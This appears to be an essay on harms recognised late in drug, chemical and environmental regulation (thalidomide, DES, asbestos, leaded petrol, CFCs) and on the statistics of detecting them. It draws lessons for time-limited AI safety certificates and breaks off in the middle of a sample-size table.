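# Delayed Harm in Drug, Chemical and Environmental Regulation, and What It Implies for AI Safety Certificates with an End Date

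## Five products whose harms were recognised late

*Delayed harm* is harm that people recognise only after the product responsible is in wide use. The damage may take years to develop, or it may appear quickly and go unexplained. The main harms of thalidomide, diethylstilbestrol (DES), asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were all delayed in this sense.

These histories bear on how far to trust a time-limited finding that an AI system is safe. Doctors and historians wrote them without AI in mind, so the comparison is an analogy. It is closest where a product passed a safety check and still caused slow harm, which happened less often than the usual accounts suggest.

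### The products and their dates

**Thalidomide** was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal launched in October 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies marketed the drug in 46 countries and that it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children.

**DES** is a synthetic oestrogen that the English chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made in 1938. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1941 for four uses, including menopausal symptoms (Embryo Project Encyclopedia, *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) in the US*), and added the prevention of miscarriage in 1947 (Institute of Medicine, *DES Case Study*, 1994). DES did not prevent miscarriage, and it caused a rare vaginal cancer in a small fraction of the daughters exposed to it in the womb. Nobody knows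 how many people were exposed. The Institute of Medicine put the figure at 1.5 million babies by 1971, while *The DES story*, by Ibarreta and Swan, cites an official estimate of 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States alone.

**Asbestos** is a group of fibrous, heat-resistant minerals. Mining of the "white" variety began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Asbestos dust scars the lungs (asbestosis) and causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Around 2001, Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* estimated that the minerals would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

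**Leaded petrol**, which went on sale in the United States in 1923, contained the additive tetraethyl lead to prevent engine knock. Exhaust spread the lead through air, dust and soil, and lead damages the nervous system, especially in children. Some public-health scientists objected as early as 1925, after workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning.

**CFCs** are synthetic gases that were used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. High in the atmosphere they break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The chemists F. S. Rowland and M. Molina warned of this in 1974, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone "hole" eleven years later. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies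 man-made substances as its primary cause.

| Product | First wide use | First credible warning | General recognition | Effective restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 for birth defects (1959–60 for nerve damage in adults) | 1961–62 | November 1961 in West Germany and Britain; 1962 in most other countries |
| DES in pregnancy | 1947 | From 1938 in animals; 1971 in people | 1971 | 1971 in the US; up to 12 years later in parts of Europe |
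| Asbestos | Late 19th century | 1898 | 1930 for asbestosis; 1964 for mesothelioma | 1998–99, British and EU bans |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1925 | 1970s | US reductions from the 1970s and road-fuel ban in 1996; last country in 2021 |
| CFCs | From the 1930s | 1974 | After 1985 | 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol |

Several of these dates depend on judgement. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, treats the warnings of 1898 and 1974 as the first clear and credible signals. The 1898 warning was a British factory inspector's description of injured lungs and jagged dust particles. Readers who know what harm was later established will find her description more convincing than her superiors did.

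Deciding when a restriction became effective also requires judgement. Britain introduced dust rules for asbestos factories in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, so 1931 is a poor date for effective restriction. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977 or 1978, depending on the source, but the ban covered only one use in one country.

How quickly the FDA acted on DES depends on which warning you count from. It acted within seven months of the human evidence of 1971, but more than thirty years after the first reports of cancer in laboratory animals, which came out before any doctor prescribed the drug to prevent miscarriage.

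### Four kinds of delay

*Latency* is the time between an exposure and the appearance of the damage it causes. DES is the plainest example. Daughters were exposed in the womb, and the cancer usually appeared between the ages of 15 and 27, with a median of 19, according to the case report *Very late recurrence of Diethylstilbestrol*. Latency can vary widely, and *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a review of 420 cases that found a small second peak at age 42. A study that followed the daughters to age 30 would have caught most of the cancers but missed that peak.

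*Detection delay* is the time between the first damage and its being traced to its cause. Here the example is thalidomide. The drug harms the embryo between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so the malformations were there to see at birth, some eight months later. The first affected child was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug was even on sale; her father worked for Grünenthal and had brought it home for his wife. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz suspected thalidomide only in November 1961, as he recalled in a 1992 lecture that Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz* reprints. That is a detection delay of almost five years for damage that any midwife could see. (William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had come to the same suspicion a few months before Lenz.)

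*Response delay* is the time between credible evidence of harm and effective action against it. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but Britain did not decide on a full ban until 1998. Gee and Greenberg quote a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the harm from delay would be large even if the true number were half that.

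*Committed harm* is harm that will still occur after use stops, because the exposure has already happened or because the substance persists. The European Environment Agency described unstoppable, decades-long "pipelines" of consequences for both asbestos and CFCs. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked only around 2000. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic (79 years after the treaty), 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those projections come from a 2022 assessment, and the next is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable published by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency. The ozone layer is recovering, and WMO (2026) ranked the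 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

In the simplest case the first three delays run end to end:

time from first exposure to effective action = latency + detection delay + response delay

In West Germany, thalidomide first caused harm roughly eight months after the first exposure. Almost five years then passed before Lenz telephoned the company with a warning, and the drug was withdrawn eleven days later. Nearly all of the lost time was detection delay.

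The delays cannot simply be added when credible evidence arrives before anyone has observed damage, because they overlap. Rowland and Molina predicted ozone loss from chemistry in 1974, so the response delay for CFCs began before the detection delay had ended. Mégie (2006) dates the issue to the early 1970s and the first international rules to the mid-1980s, and lists latency among the concepts the ozone case should bring into environmental debate. The sum also fails for asbestos, but for a different reason: each disease it causes has its own latency and was recognised at a different time.

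### Testing, surveillance and precaution

Regulators have a few ways to shorten these delays, and each works at a different moment.

*Premarket testing* means the laboratory, animal and human studies done before a product may be sold. It can prevent harm outright, but only if the harm appears during the studies. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, notes that Grünenthal's clinical studies of thalidomide were far too short for long-term effects to develop.

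*Post-market surveillance* is the organised collection and analysis of evidence about harm after a product is on sale. In December 1960 a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, published a letter in a journal about four patients with numb, prickling hands and feet who had taken thalidomide nightly for over a year. This was not post-market surveillance, because no institution had the job of collecting such letters and looking for a pattern across them. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* argues similarly that finding the cause of the birth defects quickly would have required good records over a long period and a large area, and somebody to read them.

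A *precautionary rule* allows or, more strongly, requires action before harm is proved. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* reproduces, is on the permissive side. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it does not name any measure they must take. The Delaney Clause in US food law required regulators to keep substances that cause cancer in animals out of human food, without waiting for a human case.

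### Which of the five had passed a test?

Only one of the five products fits the usual account, in which experts approve a product as safe, the public uses it for decades, and then a hidden harm comes out.

Thalidomide is weak evidence that approval tests miss slow harms. Its damage was visible within months of exposure, and only the link to the drug was recognised late. No demanding approval process had cleared it in West Germany, its home market. Grünenthal needed no formal application to begin human trials in 1955, clinical trials were not compulsory, and the country had no state drug control until 1961. The United States did require an application, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding it incomplete, and the FDA did not license the drug in those years. If anything, the case shows that a sceptical reviewer can stop a harmful drug from being licensed when its application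 is inadequate.

Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs never had to pass an approval test like the one for drugs. Asbestos was on the market decades before such tests existed. Manufacturers sold all three as industrial materials, and outsiders had to show harm afterwards. Some of that harm was slow, such as mesothelioma, which appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos. These histories are good evidence of how people find slow harms and how long they take to act, but they can't show an approval test failing, because none was required.

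DES is the exception. The FDA approved it, then approved it for preventing miscarriage, and in 1951 concluded that it was safe in pregnancy and stopped asking manufacturers for new applications for that use. The cancers appeared roughly twenty years after exposure.

Even so, the test that DES passed was a poor one. Ibarreta and Swan point out that nobody had run long-term toxicity studies, and that researchers had already reported tumours in animals. They also argue that a properly controlled trial before 1947, using methods already available, would have shown that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, and that this might have avoided the entire episode. This seems right, but the trial would have helped only because DES happened not to work. A trial that ended at delivery could not have revealed a cancer that appeared two decades later, and if DES had worked, doctors would have had a good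 reason to keep prescribing it.

### Validity period and verification horizon

A *time-bounded certificate* is a finding of safety, or a permission based on one, that lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. Such certificates appear in the EU AI Act and in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which would check an AI system against a mathematical model of the world and a written safety specification. Each certificate involves two lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The *validity period* is how long the certificate allows the product to be used. The *verification horizon* is how far into the future the consequences of use were checked before the certificate was issued. Either can be longer than the other, so a thirty-year permit may rest on a study that covers only a few hours.

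Let *V* be the validity period, *H* the verification horizon and *L* the latency of some harm. The check before sale can reveal the harm only if *H* is at least as long as *L*. If *H* is shorter, the first direct sign of harm must come from real use, at least *L* after use begins. Shortening *V* adds renewals before that sign appears, each with a safety record that looks clean, but does not make the sign appear sooner.

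Suppose the FDA had given DES a certificate in 1947 with a validity period of five years, based on a trial that followed each pregnancy to delivery. The verification horizon would have been under one year. Renewals would have fallen due in 1952, 1957, 1962 and 1967. Doctors found the first seven cancers between 1966 and 1971, and nobody published the link to DES until 1971, so a reviewer who asked only about harm to the children would probably have renewed the certificate all four times. Each renewal would have added five more years of exposed pregnancies, and the resulting cancers would have appeared only later.

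The expiry date could still have done some good. A large randomised trial published in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors went on prescribing it for almost two more decades. A reviewer who had to weigh benefit as well as harm would have had grounds to refuse renewal in 1957, fourteen years before anyone connected the drug with cancer.

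## Tests before sale: thalidomide and the rules that followed

Before launching thalidomide in 1957, Grünenthal tested the drug on animals mainly to learn whether it calmed them and what dose would kill them. Neither test could show what the drug would do to an embryo.

### What Grünenthal tested

The company's researchers published their animal results in 1956. To measure sedation, they put eight male mice in a cage hanging from a spring. Whenever the mice moved, a wire dipped into acid and produced a little hydrogen, so less hydrogen meant calmer mice. They defined "sleep" as half the normal activity, so, as Ruthenberg points out, no mouse had to fall asleep.

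Researchers tried to measure thalidomide's toxicity by finding the dose that kills half the animals (the LD50), but could not find one. Mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 300 mg/kg of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half of them. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate 30 days of dosing.

Much of this apparent safety came from poor absorption. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the company never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood, according to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (first published in 2002). George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, raised the possibility of poor absorption in print in 1960. He later tested a finely ground version in sugar solution, which Grünenthal was selling as a sedative safe for children, and found it highly toxic to mice.

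The human evidence was no better. The main clinical report covered 300 patients, had no placebo group and did not state how long anyone took the drug.

Botting is categorical that nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before people used it. Accounts differ on this. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, a study of the drug's molecular mechanism, states that the absence of limb defects in pregnant rodents contributed to the drug's approval in Europe. Botting's version is more believable, because he traces the first proper experiment on pregnant animals to Somers in November 1961, and because West Germany had no approval process for such a result to influence. (Vargesson still treats the exact extent of Grünenthal's testing as disputed.)

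In 1954, three years before the launch of thalidomide, a researcher named Berger published a study of meprobamate, another sedative. He fed the drug to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the young. Thalidomide's suppliers later argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals in those years. Berger's method was already available, but no rule required Grünenthal to use it.

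### Why species and timing mattered

A test on pregnant animals could still have missed the harm, because the usual laboratory animals are poorly suited to testing thalidomide. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice given 4,000 mg/kg did not develop the typical malformations, while a dose 8,000 times smaller, 0.5 mg/kg, is enough to cause them in humans. For a woman of average weight, a single 50 mg tablet exceeds that smaller dose.

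Biologists now know part of the reason. Thalidomide attaches to a protein called cereblon and makes human cells destroy other proteins, including SALL4, which helps the embryo form its limbs. Mouse and rat cereblon differs from human cereblon at one critical position. But *Unlocking a dark past* describes mice with a humanised cereblon that still had no limb defects, apparently because mouse SALL4 is different too. None of this was known in 1957, so it could not have helped anyone choose a better test species.

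Rabbits are sensitive to thalidomide. In April 1962, five months after the drug's withdrawal, Somers reported that pregnant rabbits given 150 mg/kg had young with shortened front legs. He later got the same effect with 30 mg/kg. Rats more often reabsorbed their embryos, which a careful researcher would have noticed as small litters. Because laboratory animals tend to eat deformed pups during the night, a careless researcher might have seen no sign of harm.

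Sources disagree about how reliably such tests would have worked. *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, which is sceptical of animal testing, quotes a review that found the drug had caused malformations "only occasionally" in experiments on about 10 strains of rat, 15 of mouse, 11 breeds of rabbit and many other animals. Botting, who defends animal testing, replies that many of the negative results came from bad technique. For example, thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solution, so some researchers probably gave their animals inactive remnants of the drug.

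Botting has the stronger argument on the practical question. One alarming result is enough for a regulator to stop a launch, even if other species don't react, and a competent study in rabbits would probably have produced one. But his claim that there is "no doubt" goes too far, because many researchers failed to find the harm even when they already knew what to look for.

Thalidomide's harm depends on timing as much as on species. The window for visible malformations is little more than two weeks long, though Braun and Gray (2017), in *Challenges to studying the health effects of early life environmental chemical exposures*, start it at day 21 rather than day 20. Vargesson cites reports that one tablet in that window harms up to half of pregnancies. The only kind of pregnancy study the American licensee had was of women in late pregnancy, after this window, so it would have looked reassuring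 however many women it included.

### How Frances Kelsey held up the US application

The licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA for approval to sell thalidomide on 12 September 1960. US law already required evidence that a new drug was safe, but approval was automatic if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey had joined the FDA that August. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case.

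She objected first to the quality of the evidence. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, and many were closer to testimonials than to studies. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, a pharmacologist, singled out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose and noted that this could be said of no other substance. An FDA historian quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) says she also wanted evidence of long-term toxicity, because people often take sedatives for long periods. Each time she told Merrell that the application was incomplete, the 60 days started again.

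Early in 1961 she came across Florence's letter in the *British Medical Journal*. Nerve damage was a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill, and it led her to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months, with organs too immature to clear the drug as an adult's would. Her colleagues were already worried about other drugs that had harmed newborns, but she was not expecting missing limbs.

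Merrell could offer only its study of late pregnancy. Ruthenberg reports that the company's medical director wrote the article, which was published under the name of Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician. Nulsen must also have given the drug to women earlier in pregnancy, because he delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of thalidomide. Merrell's trial therefore contained evidence of the harm, but nobody had designed it to detect that harm.

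When Kelsey pressed the point about pregnancy, Merrell's representative replied, "Had there been any problems with this they would have been observed." This reply assumed that the drug's wide use in Europe would have revealed any harm. By then thousands of affected children had been born, and German doctors had noticed the malformations but not the cause. The lack of reported problems was weak evidence of safety because nobody was looking for a link between the drug and the malformations.

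Kelsey's review did not discover the harm, though she deserves her reputation. She said her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Merrell had agreed to put warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, so a slightly better application might well have led to a US launch with a warning. The pregnancy warning would have protected fewer women than it seems, since many do not yet know they are pregnant when the period of risk begins.

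Delay saved most American families. The news from Germany came fourteen months after the application. That was long enough because the damage is visible at birth and people elsewhere were already taking the drug, but it would have been far too short for DES.

The protection was also incomplete. Merrell had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 US doctors for "trials", and Botting cites an estimate that 20,000 patients received it. The FDA learned how many doctors were involved only in April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn its application. It eventually found seventeen affected children in the US. In about half of these cases, the drug had been obtained overseas.

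### Tracing the birth defects to the drug

In Sydney, McBride came to suspect thalidomide after three births. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a child with phocomelia, a condition in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. He had never seen a case at his hospital, which handled 4,000 births a year. By 8 June there had been two more. He found from the mothers' notes that thalidomide was the only drug all three had taken, and at his urging the hospital stopped using it on 13 June. But his warning did not reach Distillers in London until 21 November, and *The Lancet* published his letter only in December. In it he reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% normally.

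German doctors took longer to identify the cause, although they had far more cases. One family gave Lenz a list of ten drugs the mother had taken during pregnancy, which did not include Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. Some mothers had taken thalidomide without knowing it, because manufacturers also put it in combination remedies, including one for influenza.

Of those who missed the link to thalidomide, a paediatrician named Weicker came closest. By August 1961 he had collected 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea because he believed that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, where he knew of no such outbreak. According to Kelsey, he had even written to American medical centres, and only one, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, reported an increase. If Weicker had known that the drug was not on sale there, the American results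 would have been powerful evidence against it, because the only reported increase was in a city where a doctor was handing out samples.

Lenz made the connection in November, after visiting two more families. Weicker then rechecked his files and found 34 mothers who had definitely taken the drug. Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still had doubts in April 1962, partly because some women who took thalidomide had healthy children. Most of these women had taken it outside the narrow window in which it causes birth defects. Warkany saw the end of the outbreak, once the drug was off the market, as the real proof.

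The usual estimate of more than 10,000 affected children covers only live births, and even that number is uncertain. The Wellcome Collection gives 24,600 live births out of about 147,000 affected pregnancies, and calls these figures conservative. *About Thalidomide*, from the Thalidomide Trust, the British charity for survivors, gives 10,000 live births but mentions a widespread belief that the drug affected as many as 100,000 babies in all. Nobody counted the miscarriages at the time, so the larger totals are rough guesses.

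Some governments did not count the survivors. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) reports that Spain's authorities denied for more than 30 years that thalidomide had been sold there, and cites an estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 affected newborns. As many as 40% of babies born with severe damage died in infancy.

### New rules in the United States and Britain

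Congress had been arguing over drug reform for years. After newspapers reported on Kelsey and the thousand doctors, it passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. The main changes were these:

- A new drug could go on sale only after the FDA actively approved it. Silence no longer counted as consent, and the agency had 180 days instead of 60.
- Manufacturers had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies, as well as that it was safe.
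- Patients had to consent before taking an unapproved drug in a trial.
- Companies had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.

Regulations that followed in 1963 required companies to show the FDA their animal test results before giving a drug to any person. Kelsey thought this was the greatest change.

The requirement to prove that a drug worked did little to address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It would have done far more against DES, which was prescribed to prevent miscarriage but did not prevent it.

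Britain had no approval system to strengthen. In May 1963 the politician Kenneth Robinson told Parliament that any manufacturer could sell any drug, however inadequately tested. The government set up the Committee on the Safety of Drugs the following month to review the evidence for each new product. Its experts expected at least the tests an industry panel had recommended, including new ones for harm to the fetus.

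Those tests required two species, a rodent and the rabbit, and three dose levels. Researchers dosed the animals from the first day of pregnancy until the day before birth. They then opened the uterus, counted the dead and reabsorbed embryos, and examined the living ones. In a second round, they followed the young to weaning and stained their skeletons to show missing or misshapen bones. Almost all of these details address ways a test of thalidomide could have failed.

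However, the groups were tiny, with a minimum of five pregnant rodents or three pregnant rabbits in the untreated comparison group. If a dosed group also had three rabbits and the drug harmed half of all pregnancies, at least one rabbit would show the harm about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If the drug harmed one pregnancy in a thousand, the chance would be 0.3%. High doses make harm easier to detect, but a test like this works best for drugs as destructive as thalidomide.

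People outside medicine have since borrowed the model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most capable AI systems to get a regulator's permission before training and before release, and cites the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 as precedents. Its detailed procedure comes mainly from aircraft certification, in which the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer runs experiments to meet each one. The proposal identifies writing a comprehensive list as one of its main difficulties. Thalidomide illustrates this difficulty, because the requirements that mattered in 1957 did not cover pregnancy.

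### The animal tests a new drug faces today

Regulators and drug companies now agree on most testing guidelines internationally. For an ordinary drug in tablet form, the company takes roughly these steps, some before the first human dose and others during human trials.

1. Researchers give animals single doses and monitor the heart, breathing and nervous system.
2. They dose two species repeatedly, usually a rodent and either dogs or monkeys. If people will take the drug for a long time, these studies last up to six months in rodents and nine months in the other species. Researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, and pathologists examine the organs afterwards.
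3. They test bacteria, cultured cells and usually live rodents for damage to genes and chromosomes. This takes weeks and can give an early warning of cancer.
4. They run three kinds of reproductive study. One covers mating and fertility. Another doses pregnant animals, usually rats and rabbits, while the embryos' organs form. The last doses rats from early pregnancy until weaning, then raises the young to adulthood and mates them.
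5. If people will take the drug for six months or more, researchers usually dose rats every day for two years, which is most of a rat's life, and count the tumours. They also study mice, either for two years or for about six months in a strain bred to develop tumours quickly. Since 2022 companies have been able to argue, from other evidence, that the two-year rat study would add nothing.

The cancer study gets around the limit that latency sets on premarket testing because rats age much faster than people. A two-year study in rats can reveal a cancer that would take decades to appear in a patient, provided that the disease develops in both species and at a rate proportional to their lifespans. But rats given large amounts of the sweetener saccharin, for example, develop bladder tumours through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people.

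US regulators are trying to rely less on animal tests. In December 2022 Congress replaced the reference to animal tests in drug law with the broader term "nonclinical tests", and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal studies. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance recommending fewer long primate studies, or none, for certain monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from laboratory-produced antibodies. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on how companies can validate alternatives such as human cells and computer models. In September the FDA (2026) issued a direct final rule clarifying that companies may use non-animal methods, where appropriate, before human trials. NAVS (2026), an anti-vivisection group, complains that the FDA's plan sets no hard deadlines for ending particular animal tests.

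The FDA defends the change by noting that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies are never approved, often because human trials show problems with safety or effectiveness. That failure rate is a good reason to want better tests, but it is a poor measure of how much harm animal tests prevent, because it excludes every dangerous drug that companies abandoned after seeing its effects on animals. It also provides little information about slow harms, which may not appear during the human trials either.

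With the new methods, a test in human cells could now quickly detect thalidomide's effect on SALL4, because human cells contain the version of cereblon that mice lack. But such a test depends on knowing that SALL4 matters, which took researchers more than half a century to learn. Tests in pregnant rabbits showed within five months that the drug caused birth defects, and they didn't require anyone to know the mechanism.

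### Which delayed harms the tests would catch

Today's tests would almost certainly stop thalidomide from reaching pregnant women. The rabbit study alone would probably be enough, and the lost litters in rats would add to the concern. The tests would be less certain to catch the nerve damage, because most of the patients in the early reports had taken the drug for a year or more, and the longest routine animal study before the cancer studies lasts nine months.

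DES is a harder case. A modern regulator would take the early reports of tumours in animals far more seriously than the FDA did in 1947, and that would probably be enough to keep the drug away from pregnant women. But two standard animal studies could both miss the harm to the daughters. The cancer study follows animals into old age but starts dosing them after weaning. The reproductive study exposes them in the womb but usually ends once they have grown up and mated, before most tumours would appear. A drug that caused cancer only after exposure in the womb, and did not damage genes, could pass both. If patients took it for just a few weeks, the company would usually not have to run the cancer study.

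Tests before sale can also miss rare harms and harms that depend on a feature of human biology that the test animals lack. Running the same studies for longer does not solve either problem.

CFCs would have passed nearly every test before sale. They are barely toxic to animals that breathe them at ordinary concentrations, and animal tests cannot detect damage to the ozone layer.

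## How large and how long a study must be to catch a delayed harm

A human trial can reveal a delayed harm only if enough people take the product and researchers follow them for long enough. Enrolling more people often cannot make up for follow-up that is too short.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose that a product will eventually harm a fraction *p* of its users, and that a share *F(T)* of those cases appears within *T* years of first use. During a study lasting *T* years, each user has a chance of *pF(T)* of falling ill and a chance of 1 − *pF(T)* of staying well. If users fall ill independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them stay well is (1 − *pF(T)*)ⁿ. Therefore:

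chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *pF(T)*)ⁿ

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this formula. If *q* = *pF(T)*, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case leaves a 5% chance of seeing none, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *n* ≈ 3/*q*.

If a drug harms 1 user in 1,000 and every case appears during the study, the study needs about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% of the cases appear in time, it needs about 300,000. If none do, a study of any size will miss the harm.

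Doctors often use the rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no deaths that zero events in *n* patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 3/*n*. For a delayed harm, that limit applies only to *pF(T)*, the risk of harm that appears before the study ends. A study of 3,000 people with no cases puts the limit at 1 in 1,000. If only 1% of cases appear by then, the product could still eventually harm 1 user in 10.

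Nobody knows *F(T)* for a new product, but asbestos shows how slowly it can rise. *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012) cites a review of 1,105 mesothelioma cases. The earliest case came 11 years after first exposure, the median was 32 years, and a third of the cases took 40 years or more. The table applies those figures to an imaginary product that causes mesothelioma in 1 user in 1,000.

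| Length of study | Share of cases that have appeared | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | No number is enough |
| 20 years | 4% | 75,000 |
| 32 years | 50% | 6,000 |
| 40 years | 67% | 4,500 |

These numbers assume that researchers recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the study needs twice as many people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such evidence, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

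How much a clean result should reassure a reviewer also depends on what else the reviewer knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the result with all earlier evidence about the risk, and warns that deliberately cautious upper limits can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug harms 1 user in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Then 3,000 people complete a trial without a case. If every case would have appeared by the end of the trial, the reviewer's estimated chance that the drug is harmful should fall from 10% to about 0.5%. If only 1% of cases would have appeared, it should fall only to 9.7%.

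### What regulators ask for

ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), usually called E1, is the main international guideline on trial size. ICH is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on testing standards. E1 covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people in total take the drug before approval, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year.

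If none of 1,500 people suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its early rate at 1 in 500. For the 100 people who take the drug for a year, the bound is 3 in 100 if none of them is harmed, as the guideline notes. A drug that seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000 during the first year would have less than a 10% chance of causing even one case in that group. ICH acknowledges this limitation and does not expect trials to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

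One reason the guideline gives for its short studies is that most side effects first occur within a few months, though it says the information on timing was incomplete. That information is also biased, because researchers who follow patients for only months will mostly find harms that appear within months.

E1 does ask for a larger or longer study if there is reason to fear a late harm, such as results in animals or experience with a related drug. This exception would probably have applied to DES, given the early reports of tumours in animals, but it gives no protection against a late harm that nobody suspects.

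Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, argue that the long-term groups are too small and propose 1,000 to 1,500 people. That would lower the one-year ceiling from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Larger groups would make it easier to detect harms that appear within a year, but would not help detect harms that take five years to appear.

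Companies do not always meet even the existing recommendations. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, the median medicine had been studied in 1,787 people. But only 54% of those meant for long-term use met the six-month recommendation, compared with about 80% in Duijnhoven's study of the previous decade.

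That decline is probably much smaller than it looks. Of the 71 medicines that fell short, 57 did so because their public assessment reports gave no usable figure for six-month use, whereas Duijnhoven and colleagues had counted missing figures as passes.

### A smaller, longer study: Picato

Picato was a gel for actinic keratosis, a skin condition that comes from too much sun and can turn into cancer. The EU authorised it in November 2012. Bouwman and colleagues report that 1,165 people had used it in trials, none for more than three days.

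According to *Ingenol mebutate gel (Picato)*, a 2019 notice from the British medicines regulator, the gel's presumed mechanism and an animal study had raised the possibility that it could cause cancer. Regulators had judged the risk low but asked the company for a three-year safety study.

That study had only 484 patients. EMA's *Risks of Picato for actinic keratosis outweigh benefits*, the European regulator's account of its review, reports skin cancer in the treated area in 15 of 240 patients who used Picato, against 5 of 244 who used another treatment, imiquimod. A closely related substance also did worse than an inactive gel in four 14-month trials, with tumours in 7.7% of patients against 2.9%, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because imiquimod prevents cancers. The EU suspended Picato in January 2020. Because it followed people for three years, the 484-patient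 study found a harm that the original trials had missed, even though they were more than twice its size.

### Rare diseases and common ones

The formula assumes that nobody gets the disease without the product, which is nearly true for some diseases. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives the example of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The disease is so rare that researchers would expect no cases in a trial of any feasible size. A single well-documented case with no other likely explanation is therefore a warning, even without a comparison group. For the same reason, three babies with phocomelia were enough to make McBride suspect thalidomide.

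With a common disease, researchers have to compare users with similar people who do not use the product, and the difference must be large enough to stand out from chance. Let *a* be the fraction of the comparison group who get the disease and *b* the fraction of users. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

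The top of the fraction measures random variation, which grows as the disease becomes more common. The bottom is the square of the extra harm. Suppose that a drug adds one case per 1,000 users:

| How common the disease is without the drug | People needed |
|---|---|
| Practically unknown | 3,000 users, with no comparison group |
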